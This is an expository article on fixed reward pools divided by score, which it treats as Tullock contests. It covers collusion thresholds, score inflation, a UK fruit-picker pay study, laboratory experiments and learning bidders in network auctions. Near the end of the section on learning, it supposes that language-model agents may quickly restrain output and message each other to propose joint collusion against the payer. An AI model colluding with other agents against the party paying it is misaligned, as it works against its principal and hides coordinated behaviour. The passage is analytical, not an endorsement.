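# Reward pools shared in proportion to score, and collusion among the learning agents paid from them

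## How a fixed pool divided by score works

A proportional-share pool is a fixed sum of money that a payer divides among contributors in proportion to their scores, so a contributor with a tenth of the total score receives a tenth of the money. Some employers divide bonuses this way, and music streaming services divide royalties this way. The Bitcoin network uses a closely related rule to pay the owners of the computers that maintain it. The payer knows the total payment in advance but not how much work it will buy, because that depends on how many people compete for the money and whether they find a way to collect it for less work.

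Economists call this game a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who from 1967 onwards studied how much lobbyists would spend to win a government favour. In the textbook version, one lobbyist wins the whole prize, with a probability equal to its share of total spending, whereas a pool divides the prize in those proportions. The difference does not matter to anyone who cares only about average earnings, because a one-in-four chance of 100 is worth the same on average as a quarter of 100. Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2018), in *Indefinitely Repeated Contests*, treat the two versions as strategically equivalent for that reason, so the large literature on lobbying contests applies more or less directly to shared pools.

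### The competitive outcome

Call the pool R, the contribution of contributor i xᵢ, and the sum of all contributions X. Each unit costs its producer c. Suppose for the moment that the score measures contributions exactly. In each round contributor i then earns

R·xᵢ/X − c·xᵢ

Contributing a little more raises i's share, but it also enlarges X and so dilutes every unit already in the pool, i's own included. The two effects together make an extra unit worth R(X − xᵢ)/X², and i does best to keep adding units until that figure has fallen to c. Once every contributor has reached this point, none can gain by changing its own contribution alone. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium, and it is the competitive outcome of the pool. With n equal contributors the total is n times what each one gives, and solving for the individual contribution x yields

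x = R(n − 1)/(n²c), with a profit of R/n² for each contributor.

Cornes and Hartley proved in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (2001) that a pool of this kind has exactly one equilibrium, even when some contributors are more efficient than others.

With a pool of 100, a cost of 1 per unit and four contributors, each contributor provides 18.75 units, receives 25 and keeps 6.25 after costs. The payer gets 75 units for its 100.

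The profit formula does not contain the cost c. If a new tool halves everyone's costs, everyone contributes twice as much and earns the same profit as before, so the whole benefit goes to the payer. A contributor gains from a lower cost only if its cost falls relative to its rivals' costs.

### Joint restraint and what holds it together

If all four contributors cut back from 18.75 units to 1, each still receives 25, because the pool depends only on the ratios between scores and each still has a quarter of the total. But each now spends only 1 and keeps 24. *A partially exclusive rent-seeking contest* (Leppälä, 2021) makes the same observation about a wider family of contests, where any level of effort leads to the same division of the prize as long as everyone chooses it. The contributors' joint profit is R − cX, which rises as X shrinks towards zero. Cutting back together like this is joint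 restraint, the basic form of collusion against the payer.

Contributors cannot all settle at zero, because if nobody else contributes, any contribution, however small, takes the entire pool. Ghosh (2023) points out in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* that no best reply exists in that situation, since half of any winning contribution would have won just as much.

The same feature gives each contributor an incentive to abandon restraint whenever contributions are low. When the others contribute S units between them, a contributor's most profitable contribution is √(RS/c) − S. Against three rivals giving 1 unit each, this is about 14.3 units, which makes up 83% of the total score and earns about 68.4 in a single round, so a contributor who considered only the current round would defect immediately.

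Repeated play changes the calculation, because the others can punish. The simplest threat is permanent reversion, which game theorists call a grim trigger: after any defection everyone goes back to the competitive outcome for good. Whether this deters depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. Restraint at 1 unit each holds if

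24/(1 − δ) ≥ 68.4 + 6.25·δ/(1 − δ)

which works out at δ ≥ (68.4 − 24)/(68.4 − 6.25), or about 0.71. In general the threshold is the gain from defecting, divided by the gap between the defector's profit and the competitive profit. Brookins and Jindapon (2024), in *Collusion in Large Contests*, derived it for any number of contributors and any degree of restraint. For the pool of 100 with four contributors, their formula gives these values:

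| Each contributes | Payer receives | Each earns | A lone defector earns | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | no gain | 0 |
| 15 | 60 | 10 | 10.8 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 40 | 15 | 20.5 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 37.5 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 4 | 24 | 68.4 | 0.71 |
| almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 25 | almost 100 | 0.80 |

The bottom row generalizes to n contributors. With contributions near zero, a defector collects about R, a loyal member R/n and a competitor R/n². The threshold for δ, the chance of another round, is therefore (1 − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n²), which equals n/(n + 1). That is two thirds for two contributors, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. A group of n can therefore hold contributions near zero only if it expects the game to last at least n + 1 rounds, counting the present one.

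The formula gives the payer less assurance about large groups than it appears to. Brookins and Jindapon also show that for every discount factor above zero, the threat can sustain some degree of restraint, so even an impatient group can reduce its contributions slightly. The reward for colluding also grows with the group, since a hundred competing contributors keep only 1% of the pool between them. Short rounds make collusion easier too, because contributors discount the next round very little. A contributor who discounts the future at 5% a year and is paid daily has a daily discount factor of about 0.99986, enough in principle for a group of some 7,000.

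The difficulty of noticing a defection probably limits collusion in large groups. If the others take k rounds to detect a defection and react, δ^k must reach the threshold, rather than δ. A three-round delay raises the required δ in the four-person example from 0.71 to 0.89. But punishment doesn't have to last forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, three rounds of competitive play are enough to cancel the profit from one round of defection. Researchers who suspect that learning programs collude look for a reward-punishment scheme, which is a strategy that cooperates while the others do and retaliates for a time after a defection.

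A scoring rule that awards points just for participating can help colluders, because it makes defection less profitable. Boudreau and Shunda (2015), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise*, added a fixed, unearned amount to every contributor's score as a stand-in for luck and found that collusion became easier. In the running example, if each of the four contributors gets one free point, a defector has to outweigh the other three's free points, just as it had to outweigh three real units before. The discount factor needed to hold contributions at zero then drops from 0.80 to 0.71.

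People in laboratory experiments follow this theory only loosely. Brookins and Jindapon had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, where the competitive outcome is for each player to spend 22.5. Players began by spending roughly 40 to 60, then spent less as they gained experience. Those who faced an 80% chance of another round spent about 11 units less than those who faced a 50% chance, which is the direction theory predicts. *Indefinitely repeated contests* (2021), by Brookins and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with pairs, in which longer horizons lowered spending, though less so as players gained experience. Players also cooperated somewhat less when they shared the prize than when one of them won it all. Overspending is nearly universal in such experiments, and a payer has little reason to worry that people will hold back their spending over a few dozen rounds.

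### Entry, crowding and several pools

At the competitive outcome, the contributors spend a total of R(n − 1)/n. Out of a pool of 100, two contributors spend 50, four spend 75, ten spend 90 and a hundred spend 99. With many contributors, nearly all the money goes into effort, but each newcomer adds less to the total than the one before. When a fifth contributor joins the original four, each ends up spending 16. The total rises only from 75 to 80, because the newcomer's 16 displaces 11 that the others were spending. The newcomer's income of 20 comes entirely out of the others' receipts. Economists use the term crowding for entry or extra effort that mainly takes share from other contributors.

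Entry stops when it no longer pays. If joining costs a fixed amount F per round, for equipment or registration, a contributor covers it only while R/n² is at least F. That limits the number of contributors to about

n = √(R/F)

With an entry cost of F = 1, the pool of 100 supports ten contributors, and the payer would have to quadruple the pool to double that number. The ten contributors make no profit, because they spend 90 on contributions and 10 on entry, which is the whole pool. The tenth entrant spends 1 to join and 9 to contribute, but raises the total contributions the payer receives by only 1.1 units.

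This limit rises if the insiders collude to hold their contributions near zero. Each member then earns almost R/n instead of R/n², so joining pays until there are R/F members, or a hundred in the example. If newcomers also hold back, entry costs use up the money and the payer gets almost nothing in return. Newcomers who contribute more than the insiders take most of the pool and force them to compete. Free entry therefore protects the payer only if newcomers are not easily recruited into the collusion.

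When contributors have different costs, Cornes and Hartley's analysis gives a contributor with unit cost cᵢ the share 1 − cᵢX/R, or nothing if that number is negative. The pool pays R/X per unit, so anyone whose unit cost is higher than that stays out. Four contributors with a cost of 1 bring the pay per unit down to 1.33, so a fifth with a cost of 1.40 does not enter. Ten of them bring it down to 1.11, and a rival whose cost is only 12% higher than theirs drops out. Cornes and Hartley also found that unequal costs among the n contributors who remain lower their total spending below (n − 1)/n of the pool.

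Real contestants probably don't spend this much, at least in lobbying. Leppälä reviews evidence that lobbyists usually spend only a small fraction of what the favours are worth, a puzzle economists call the Tullock paradox. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including limited entry, risk aversion, and collusion in repeated play, while Leppälä suggests that many lobbies are not really competing for the same prize. A pool with a published size and published scores fits the model much better than lobbying does, but (n − 1)/n is still better treated as a benchmark than as a forecast.

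When several pools are open, contributors have to divide their effort. *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (2020) proves that, when players with fixed budgets face a series of proportional contests, spending in proportion to the size of each prize is an equilibrium. For example, someone with 60 hours and three pools worth 100, 50 and 50 would spend 30, 15 and 15 hours on them. The same pattern appears without fixed budgets if contributors can move freely, because they leave any pool that pays less per unit of effort than another until the rates are about equal. So when a payer enlarges its pool, some of the extra effort it attracts comes from other pools.

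### The pool as a market

Most research on collusion among learning programs concerns prices, but it also bears on pools because a pool is mathematically equivalent to a form of Cournot competition. In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the total quantity X determines the price. If the price is R/X, a firm selling xᵢ units has revenue of xᵢ·R/X and costs of c·xᵢ, which gives the same payoff formula as the pool. Buyers then always spend R in total, so if quantity rises by 1%, the price falls by about 1% (a demand elasticity of one). Menezes and Quiggin (2009), in *Markets for Influence*, credit this equivalence to Koji Okuguchi and Ferenc Szidarovszky, who published it in the 1990s.

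Agents that jointly hold back are therefore acting as a cartel, cutting output to raise the price. In the running example, the price per unit rises from 1.33 at the competitive outcome to 25 when everyone contributes 1.

An ordinary cartel cuts output only up to a point. Suppose that price starts at 21 and falls by 1 with every unit sold, and that each unit costs 1 to produce. The cartel does best by selling 10 units at a price of 11, which is half the output that full competition would produce. If it cut further, it would lose more revenue than it saved in costs. A fixed pool pays the same total however little the agents produce, so each further cut lowers their costs without lowering their revenue. A cartel of these agents would therefore keep cutting from any positive output unless an outside limit stopped it, either a minimum score or a smallest possible unit of work.

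Pools match the markets in pricing studies exactly only under certain conditions. Dickson and Hartley (2009), in *Bilateral oligopoly and quantity competition*, compared Cournot competition with a "market share game", in which total revenue is set first and sellers then compete for portions of it. They showed that the two games have the same equilibria only where the elasticity of demand is one. Menezes and Quiggin, who treat contestants as buyers of influence, add that the outcome also depends on what the players choose. With four contestants and a prize of 100, the group spends 75 if each fixes its expenditure, 60 if each fixes the amount of influence it wants, and the full 100 if each names a price. Pricing studies in which firms set prices and customers can choose not to buy are therefore good evidence about whether learning agents come to collude, but weaker evidence about how much they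 would collude in a pool.

### Three ways to game a pool

Joint restraint requires several contributors to lower their real contributions together. A payer can recognise it when the total score falls but the pool stays the same. Restraint is profitable because the pool is fixed, so a payer can also make it less profitable by shrinking the pool when contributions fall.

Score inflation means raising a score without making the contribution it is supposed to measure, and one contributor can do it alone. Suppose that faking a point costs 0.25 and earning one honestly costs 1. A single faker among the four would score about 94, take 62.5% of the pool and earn 39 instead of 6.25, while each honest contributor would make a loss of 6.25. The others then have a strong reason to fake too. Once all four are faking, each has 75 points, spends 18.75 on fakery and earns 6.25, the same profit as when all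 were honest, and the payer gets nothing. The total score has quadrupled, so a payer who watches only the score would think that contributions had risen. The economist Anne Krueger analysed an old example in 1974, the allocation of import licences in proportion to factory capacity. Capacity served as the score, which gave firms reason to build plant they did not need.

Contributors who score one another can also collude to inflate each other's scores. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models reviewers for scientific conferences who arrange to review each other's papers and mark them up. If each threatens to stop cooperating permanently once the other defects, the arrangement can last when the discount factor, multiplied by the probability that the relationship continues for another round, is at least what a reviewer loses by returning the favour divided by what they gain from receiving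 it. The same logic applies when contributors agree to withhold work, but here they exchange false praise instead.

A contributor can also change the number of identities under which it appears. Someone who splits 18.75 units between two accounts still receives 25, because shares under a strictly proportional rule add up. Theorists studying Bitcoin's mining reward have proved formal theorems about this neutrality. It disappears if the payer divides the pool in proportion to the square root of contributions, perhaps to help small contributors. Two half-sized accounts then carry 41% more weight than one, so extra identities, known as Sybils, become worth creating. Giving each account free points has the same effect. In *Merger and collusion in contests*, Huck, Konrad and Müller studied whether firms that cooperate in a contest should keep all their products in it, and found that the answer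 depends on the curvature of the rule that converts contributions into weight.

Even under the strictly proportional rule, where splitting a score doesn't change its total payout, splitting the decisions can. If one of the four contributors hands its work to two agents who each maximise their own profit, the five competitors earn 4 each, and the owner collects 8 instead of 6.25. If two of the four instead merge into a single decision-maker, their joint profit falls from 12.5 to 11.1, while each outsider's profit rises from 6.25 to 11.1. A contributor may therefore prefer a few uncoordinated programs to one, which benefits the payer because they compete harder.

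### How contributors learn

The argument from discount factors assumes that contributors understand the game and foresee each other's punishments. Real contributors adjust by trial and error or by a programmed routine, and the outcome depends on how they adjust. Ghosh studied one of the simplest routines, in which contributors take turns switching to the most profitable response to the others' current contributions. Equal contributors quickly reach the competitive outcome this way, but unequal ones can cycle without settling.

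People given enough time learn to restrain their output. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, put 72 students into a market with a fixed total revenue of 120 and a unit cost of 10, so it worked like a reward pool. The students played in twos or threes for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, changing partners twice. Nobody told them the payoff formula, but they could see what everyone had produced and earned. In pairs, where the competitive outcome is 3 units each, median output fell from 4.54 over the first 50 rounds to 0.28 over the last 400, close to the permitted minimum of 0.1. In groups of three, where the competitive outcome is 2.67, it fell from 3.46 to 2.08, so adding one player made restraint much weaker. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews other quantity experiments, most of which also found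 more collusion between two firms than among three or more.

Restraint in a small group can evidently grow out of very simple habits, since the students had not worked out a threat. At first they copied whoever had earned the most. As long as a unit brings in more than it costs, the top earner is always the biggest producer, so copying drove output up. Later they tended to match the others' quantities and to keep moving in any direction that had just raised their profit. When everyone moves together, cutting output raises profit, and matching automatically punishes anyone who defects by producing more. Friedman and colleagues found no sign that the students ever learned their most profitable reply.

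A learning method is called no-regret if its average payoff comes to match what the best single fixed action would have earned in hindsight. Regret is the gap between the two, and it must shrink towards zero over time. Programs that all keep their contributions low fail this test. If four programs each contribute 1 unit, each earns 24 a round, but any one of them could have earned 68.4 with the best fixed contribution against the same moves by the others. Its regret therefore stays at 44.4 a round for as long as the arrangement lasts. No-regret methods pull towards competition because this comparison holds the others' moves fixed and so ignores any retaliation.

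Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. After each round, it moves that estimate a small step towards the reward it just received plus the discount factor δ times the highest estimate in the next situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. If the situation includes everyone's contributions in the previous round, the program can learn to respond differently to restraint and defection. This is all a reward-punishment scheme requires, so no programmer has to write one.

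An agent can also be built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. The agent reads a description of the pool and the record of past rounds, then replies with its next contribution. It needs no practice in the particular game. Its training text includes a great deal about cartels and game theory, so it may begin limiting its contributions within the first few rounds, whereas the students needed hundreds. If the agents can exchange messages, it can also propose outright that they all limit their contributions.

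## Fruit pickers paid from a fixed wage bill

For the first half of the 2002 picking season, a soft-fruit farm in the United Kingdom divided its wages among the pickers in proportion to how much each had picked. It then switched to an ordinary piece rate without warning. *Relative and Absolute Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2004) compares how fast the same people picked before and after the switch.

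### The pay formula

The farm always paid by the kilogram, but under the first scheme it did not settle the rate until the end of the day. A supervisor announced a provisional rate in the morning and could then revise it to fit this formula:

rate per kilogram = target hourly wage ÷ average kilograms picked per hour in the field

The target wage was the legal minimum wage plus a constant that management chose at the start of the season. A picker who worked at average speed earned the target wage, and one who worked 20% faster earned 20% more.

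Suppose 40 people pick in one field for eight hours and the target wage is £5 an hour. If they average 10 kilograms an hour, the rate is 50p a kilogram and the farm pays £1,600 for 3,200 kilograms. If they all pick at half that speed, the rate doubles to £1 and the farm pays the same £1,600 for 1,600 kilograms. The field's wage bill is a fixed pool, and each picker's share of it equals their share of the fruit. A picker who works faster than the others therefore earns more, much as they would under a piece rate, but the group's total pay depends only on the hours worked.

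The pool did grow with the number of people and hours the farm put into a field. A 41st picker would add another £40, so a newcomer who worked at average speed would not reduce the others' pay. Only faster picking could cause crowding on this farm.

The management had a good reason to use a rate that follows the average, because weather and the state of the field affect everyone's speed and such a rate protects pickers from a bad day. The farm had to top up anyone whose earnings fell below the minimum wage, and it made clear that it would dismiss people who repeatedly needed this. But the average picker earned more than the minimum whatever the field's average speed, so the threat applied only to people who were slow compared with the rest of the field and did not stop everyone from slowing down together.

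### The switch to piece rates

Managers eventually decided that the pickers were too slow and changed the pay scheme. The supervisor still chose a rate in the morning, based on how much fruit they expected people to pick, but could no longer revise it. Picking faster therefore stopped reducing anyone else's pay that day.

The farm announced the change on the day it took effect, so the pickers could not adjust beforehand. The study covers 108 days of picking between mid-May and the end of August, 54 under each scheme, and follows 142 workers across 22 fields. Each worker had picked for at least ten field-days both before and after the switch. The farm tracked every picker's fruit electronically with a personal bar code, which gave the economists 10,215 records, each covering one worker in one field on one day.

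Bandiera and colleagues found that the average worker picked at least 50% more per hour under piece rates, and that the improvement lasted. The quality of the picking did not fall, and faster workers did not replace slower ones. By contrast, when the economist Edward Lazear studied windscreen fitters who moved from fixed wages to piece rates, he found that output rose by 44% but attributed half of that rise to changes in who worked there.

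The main weakness of the design is that the whole farm switched on the same day, so no group stayed on the old scheme for comparison. Pickers may have become faster with practice, or the fruit may have been easier to pick later in the season. The estimates adjust for many changes over time in the worker, the field and the farm, and a 50% gain is a lot for such factors to explain. A second crop, discussed below, provides a better check.

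The farm gained more from the switch than the pickers did. Supervisors generally set the new piece rates at the level the old formula would have produced, so average hourly pay should have stayed near the target. If output rises by 50% and hourly pay doesn't change, the rate per kilogram falls by a third. The pickers still had a shared reason to work slowly, since a few slow days might have persuaded the supervisor to set a higher rate later. Economists call this a ratchet effect. The higher rate would have been delayed and uncertain, which may be why this incentive was not enough to keep output down.

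### How much weight the pickers gave to one another's pay

A selfish picker in a field of N people has little reason to slow down under the pool. Picking more lowers the pay rate for everyone, but only about 1/N of that loss falls on the picker who caused it. In Bandiera and colleagues' model, the disutility of effort rises with its square, and identical, selfish pickers produce √(1 − 1/N) times as much under the pool as under piece rates. For 40 pickers that is 0.987, so the switch to piece rates should have raised output by little more than 1%.

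Full cooperation doesn't fit either, since it would have cut picking to almost nothing.

The economists therefore gave each picker a social weight, π, which measures how much a picker values a co-worker's benefit from pay compared with their own. A weight of 0 means pure selfishness and 1 means that everyone counts equally. In a fixed pool, whatever one person gains by picking more, the others lose between them. A weight of 0.5 on their loss therefore cancels half of the incentive to pick more. For identical pickers, the model then gives

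output under the pool ÷ output under piece rates = √((1 − 1/N)(1 − π))

If piece rates raise output by exactly 50%, the left-hand side is two thirds, and with 40 pickers π is about 0.54. Bandiera and colleagues allowed for differences in ability and got a similar result, estimating that the average worker places about twice as much weight on their own benefit as on that of others. In their published version, π is 0.65.

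These weights describe how people behaved but don't establish their motives. The pickers may have been selfish but misjudged the effect of their own effort. Studies of team pay, company-wide bonuses and employee share plans have found that people seem to overestimate how much their own effort affects their pay. A picker who made the same mistake would hold back to protect their own rate, without considering the others.

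The evidence on friendship counts against the explanation that workers were mistaken about their own pay, since such a mistake should not depend on who else is in the field. The economists asked the workers who their friends on the farm were, and because the groups changed daily, they could compare the same person's speed alongside different people. Under the pool, people picked more slowly when more of those around them were friends. Friends made no difference under piece rates, so the slowdown can't have come from chatting.

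The effect of friends was also stronger in smaller groups, as one would expect when the loss caused by a fast picker is shared among fewer people. Each co-worker bears a ninth of the loss in a field of ten pickers, compared with a thirty-ninth in a field of forty. People in a small group can also watch one another more easily.

### Where pickers could not see one another

The 2004 draft did not try to distinguish pickers who cared about their colleagues from selfish ones who held back for fear of retaliation. The version published in 2005, *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, addressed the question by adding a second type of fruit. The first type grew on low plants, where pickers could see how quickly their neighbours were working, while the second grew on tall, dense shrubs that hid pickers from one another. Among the shrubs, pickers were no faster under piece rates than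 under the pool, so they had held back only where they could see one another.

This result also makes a seasonal explanation less likely. If practice or better conditions had caused the increase on the low plants, output should have risen on the shrubs too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the farm did not assign pickers to crops at random and the two kinds of picking may differ in other ways.

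### Strangers in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments show how people compete for a shared prize when they have no relationship to protect. In *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014) had students compete in groups of four for a prize of 80 tokens. A computer reshuffled the groups after each of 30 rounds, and the students were not allowed to talk. Some students paid one token per unit of effort, while others faced a cost that rose with the square of effort, as in the model of the fruit farm. The experimenters set both cost schedules so that the competitive outcome was 15 units of effort per student.

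Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, put players in pairs and also reshuffled the pairs every round. They multiplied each player's effort by a random number before dividing the prize, to imitate an employer who measures performance imperfectly. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, kept players in the same groups of three for 60 rounds and varied what each player could learn about their rivals.

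| Experiment with a shared prize | Competitive outcome | Average effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, constant unit cost | 15 | 23.0 | +53% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, rising cost | 15 | 17.7 | +18% |
| Cason and colleagues, less random noise | 34.6 | 45.2 | +31% |
| Cason and colleagues, more random noise | 31.1 | 42.4 | +36% |
| Fallucchi and colleagues, own results only, last 30 rounds | 222 | 219 | −2% |
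| Fallucchi and colleagues, rivals' results shown, last 30 rounds | 222 | 265 | +19% |

None of these groups held back on average. With a constant unit cost, the four players in the first experiment together spent 92 tokens competing for a prize of 80, so they would have done better by staying out. The version with rising costs is the closest match to the farm. Its players exceeded the competitive outcome by 18%, while the fruit pickers fell short of it by roughly a third.

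The typical player was less aggressive than the averages suggest. In the constant-cost version, the median effort was 17.5, and one participant made most of the choices of the maximum, 80. Participants also put in less effort on average when they shared the prize than when one player won all of it by lottery. Average effort in the lottery version of the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues was 26.2 with constant costs and 29.0 with rising costs, although the difference from the shared prize was statistically clear only with rising costs.

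Some people like to win. When Cason and colleagues asked participants to compete once for a prize of zero, nearly 60% spent money. The 15 participants keenest to win spent about 9 units more than the others in the contests with a shared prize. Participants who disliked risk tended to spend less. Neither trait involves concern for the other players' earnings, and a desire to win works against joint restraint by raising effort.

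Reshuffling made collusion difficult in the first two experiments, since a defector usually faced new opponents in the next round. Cason and colleagues reshuffled the pairs to limit collusion because they wanted to test predictions about a game played once. Their results are a baseline for how strangers compete, but they provide little evidence about whether people who meet repeatedly would collude.

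Fallucchi and colleagues gave their groups 60 rounds to develop restraint and found no sign of collusion. Players who saw only their own results ended up close to the competitive outcome. Players who also saw their rivals' choices and earnings spent more, partly because they copied whoever had earned the most. The students in the market experiment by Friedman and colleagues also did this at first and needed hundreds of rounds to learn restraint, so 60 may have been too few.

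Other evidence from repeated contests is unsettled. In the 2021 version of their experiment, Brookins and colleagues found that people spent less when a contest had no fixed end than when it had a known end and the same expected length. Their 2018 draft had reported no significant difference and no benefit from a longer horizon.

### Altruism or fear of the others

Pickers held back when they could see one another, but seeing rivals' choices made laboratory players spend more. A likely reason is that a picker on the low plants could see which neighbour was working fast, while a laboratory player could not tell whether the same person was spending heavily each round. Fallucchi and colleagues listed the other two players' choices from highest to lowest, without names, so that nobody could follow a particular rival. The pickers also lived together on the farm for their whole stay, so an unpopular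 picker could not get away from the others after work.

The tall shrubs suggest that knowing the field's average speed isn't enough to sustain restraint. Pickers there still learned the final rate, and anyone who knew the target wage could have used it to work out how fast the field had picked. They could detect a general breakdown of restraint this way, but they couldn't tell who was responsible.

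Pure altruism doesn't easily explain this. Picking faster among the shrubs reduced co-workers' pay just as it did on the low plants, so someone who cared about that pay for its own sake should have held back in both places. Fear of social sanction fits better, because colleagues can't punish fast picking they don't see. The friendship result is also compatible with it, since friends have more ways to show their displeasure and losing a friend is worse than annoying a stranger.

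A milder form of altruism also remains possible. Many people will hold back for others as long as the others do the same, and they too need to see what their neighbours are doing. Separating this from fear would require a field where pickers could watch others without being watched. The shrubs blocked the view in both directions, and the farm's data on output and friendships don't record whether anyone told a fast picker to slow down.

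## Learning algorithms bidding for shares of a network

In a computer network, the fixed pool is the limited capacity that many users compete for. Engineers have proved that when programs do the competing, several simple kinds of learner end up at the competitive outcome. Programs that respond to what their rivals did earlier, or that try to influence how their rivals learn, can behave very differently.

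### Kelly's mechanism

The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed in 1997 that a network could share out a congested link by asking each user to name a payment and dividing the capacity in proportion to the payments. If the link carries 100 megabits a second and the payments add up to £50, the price is 50p per megabit a second, so a user who pays £10 receives 20 megabits a second. The capacity corresponds to the reward pool, the payments to the contributions, and the network to the payer. When each additional megabit is worth the same to a given user, the game is exactly a Tullock contest, and a user who values capacity twice as highly as another corresponds to a contributor with half the cost.

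Kelly proved that this rule puts the capacity to its best use if users treat the price as fixed. Each user buys until one more megabit is worth only its price, so no megabit would be worth more to somebody else. But a large user can notice that its own payment pushes the price up. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, worked out the effect. A user with a fraction s of the link stops buying when

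value of one more unit × (1 − s) = price

A user with half the link therefore stops buying capacity while another unit is still worth twice the price to that user. Small users barely affect the price and buy almost as much as before, so some capacity goes to users who value it less.

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the total value users get from the link is still at least three quarters of the maximum. They first showed that the worst case arises when each user's value per unit is constant. Suppose that the link has a capacity of 1, that one user values capacity at 1 per unit, and that a great many small users value it at v. The small users bid the price up to v. If the large user takes a fraction d, the condition above gives 1 − d = v, so the total value is

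d + (1 − d)v = d + (1 − d)²

This is lowest at d = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Giving the whole link to the large user would have produced a value of 1. The same bound holds for a network of many links, provided that users may request free capacity on any link nobody else is paying for. Without this rule, the game may have no equilibrium when a link has spare capacity, because some user can always save money by paying less for capacity it doesn't need.

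Welfare in this theorem means the users' welfare before they pay. It excludes the network's income because a payment only moves money from one party to another. If users jointly held down their bids, the network's income would collapse but this welfare would not change, so the three-quarters bound does not protect a payer against such restraint. The bound is even less useful for a pool of money, where every division has the same total value because a pound is worth the same to whoever receives it.

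Some newer rules improve on the bound. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, raise each bid to the power 1/α before dividing the capacity, then charge everyone the same price per unit. Kelly's rule is the case α = 1. With α = 1/4, users get at least 8/9 of the maximum value at equilibrium, and the guarantee approaches 100% as α shrinks towards zero. They also prove a lower limit on the seller's revenue when users' values are linear. Both guarantees assume users have reached the equilibrium of the one-round game, so they don't cover users who collude.

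### What no-regret learners do

Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009) proved that if every bidder in such a game uses a no-regret method, not necessarily the same one, their average bids and average payoffs converge to the competitive outcome. They proved this for a class of games they call socially concave, which includes a reward pool with a constant unit cost.

The proof is short when applied to a pool. Take each contributor's average contribution over a long run.

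1. Because contributor i has no regret, its average profit is at least what any fixed contribution would have earned against its rivals' actual moves.
2. Its share, xᵢ/(xᵢ + S), is a convex function of its rivals' total S. A fixed contribution therefore earns at least as much against rivals who vary as against rivals who always give their average amount. Together with step 1, this means that i earns at least the profit from the best reply to its rivals' averages.
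3. The group's total profit is R − cX, which is a straight line in X. The contributors together therefore earn exactly what they would have earned by giving their average amounts in every round.

Each contributor thus earns at least as much as it would from a best reply to the others' averages, yet the group earns only what it would if every contributor played its average. Both can be true only if the averages are already best replies to one another, which makes them the competitive outcome. In the pool of 100 with four contributors, each must average 18.75 units and earn 6.25, however the programs reach those averages.

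Contributors may be able to reach equilibrium without knowing that they are in a contest. *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (2018) analyses players who observe only their own payoffs, and gives proportional auctions as an example. It proves that a common type of no-regret learner still reaches equilibrium if the game is monotone, which roughly means that when all players adjust in the direction that helps them, they do not move away from equilibrium. *Online Monotone Games* (2017) proves that a variant of the network game with linear values is monotone.

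### Best replies and mixed populations

Programs that always switch to the best reply to their rivals' latest contributions can go from restraint to the competitive outcome in a few moves. Suppose two equal contributors share a pool of 100 and each unit costs 1, so the competitive outcome is 25 units each. If one contributes 1 unit, the other's best reply is 9. The first then moves to 21, the second to 24.8, and the first to 25.0.

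Ghosh and Goldberg proved in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) that two equal contributors always converge this quickly. When a randomly chosen member moves each time, larger groups of equals also converge, in a number of moves that grows only slightly faster than the group's size.

With two unequal contributors, Ghosh and Goldberg found cycles when one's costs are at least 6.25 times the other's. Suppose the pool is 100, and the expensive contributor has a unit cost of 1 and the cheap one 0.16. If both contribute 25, the cheap one's best reply is to raise its contribution to 100. The expensive one then can't make a profit and drops to zero. With no competition, the cheap one cuts back to a token amount. If that amount is 25, the expensive one returns with 25 and the cycle starts again. The payer receives 125, 100, 25 and 50 units in turn, an average of 75, whereas the competitive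 outcome would provide about 86.

The token amount of 25 is an assumption, needed because no best reply exists when everybody else contributes zero. Ghosh and Goldberg showed that some much smaller amounts also produce cycles. Ghosh later found a cycle, with rising unit costs, in which neither contributor ever has to reply to zero. In simulations with less unequal costs, the contributors converged.

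Real contributors often can't jump from 25 units to 100, because they have to buy equipment or hire people. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2024) proves that contributors who move gradually towards their best reply reach the competitive outcome even when their costs are very unequal, as do those who reply to their rivals' average past behaviour rather than their latest move. Persistent cycles therefore seem most likely among programs that can change their contributions instantly at no cost.

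Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, studied bidders for wireless bandwidth, who gain less from each additional unit than from the one before. They compared three main types of program. A gradient bidder moves its bid a small step in the direction that would have raised its last payoff. A dual-averaging bidder sets its bid from the sum of all such past signals, so it changes course more slowly. The third type is the best-response bidder described above. Ben Mazziane and colleagues proved that each type converges to the competitive outcome when all bidders use it, given suitable step sizes and minimum bids. In simulations with ten identical bidders and fixed step sizes, best response took 7 rounds to converge, gradient bidding 240 and dual averaging 311.

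Mixed populations behaved less predictably. When nine of the ten programs used best response, the bid of the remaining gradient or dual-averaging program kept swinging up and down. With one or eight best-response bidders, the bids settled, but not at the competitive outcome. The effect on earnings was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, average payoffs in all the mixtures were between 0.64 and 0.67, compared with about 0.655 at the competitive outcome.

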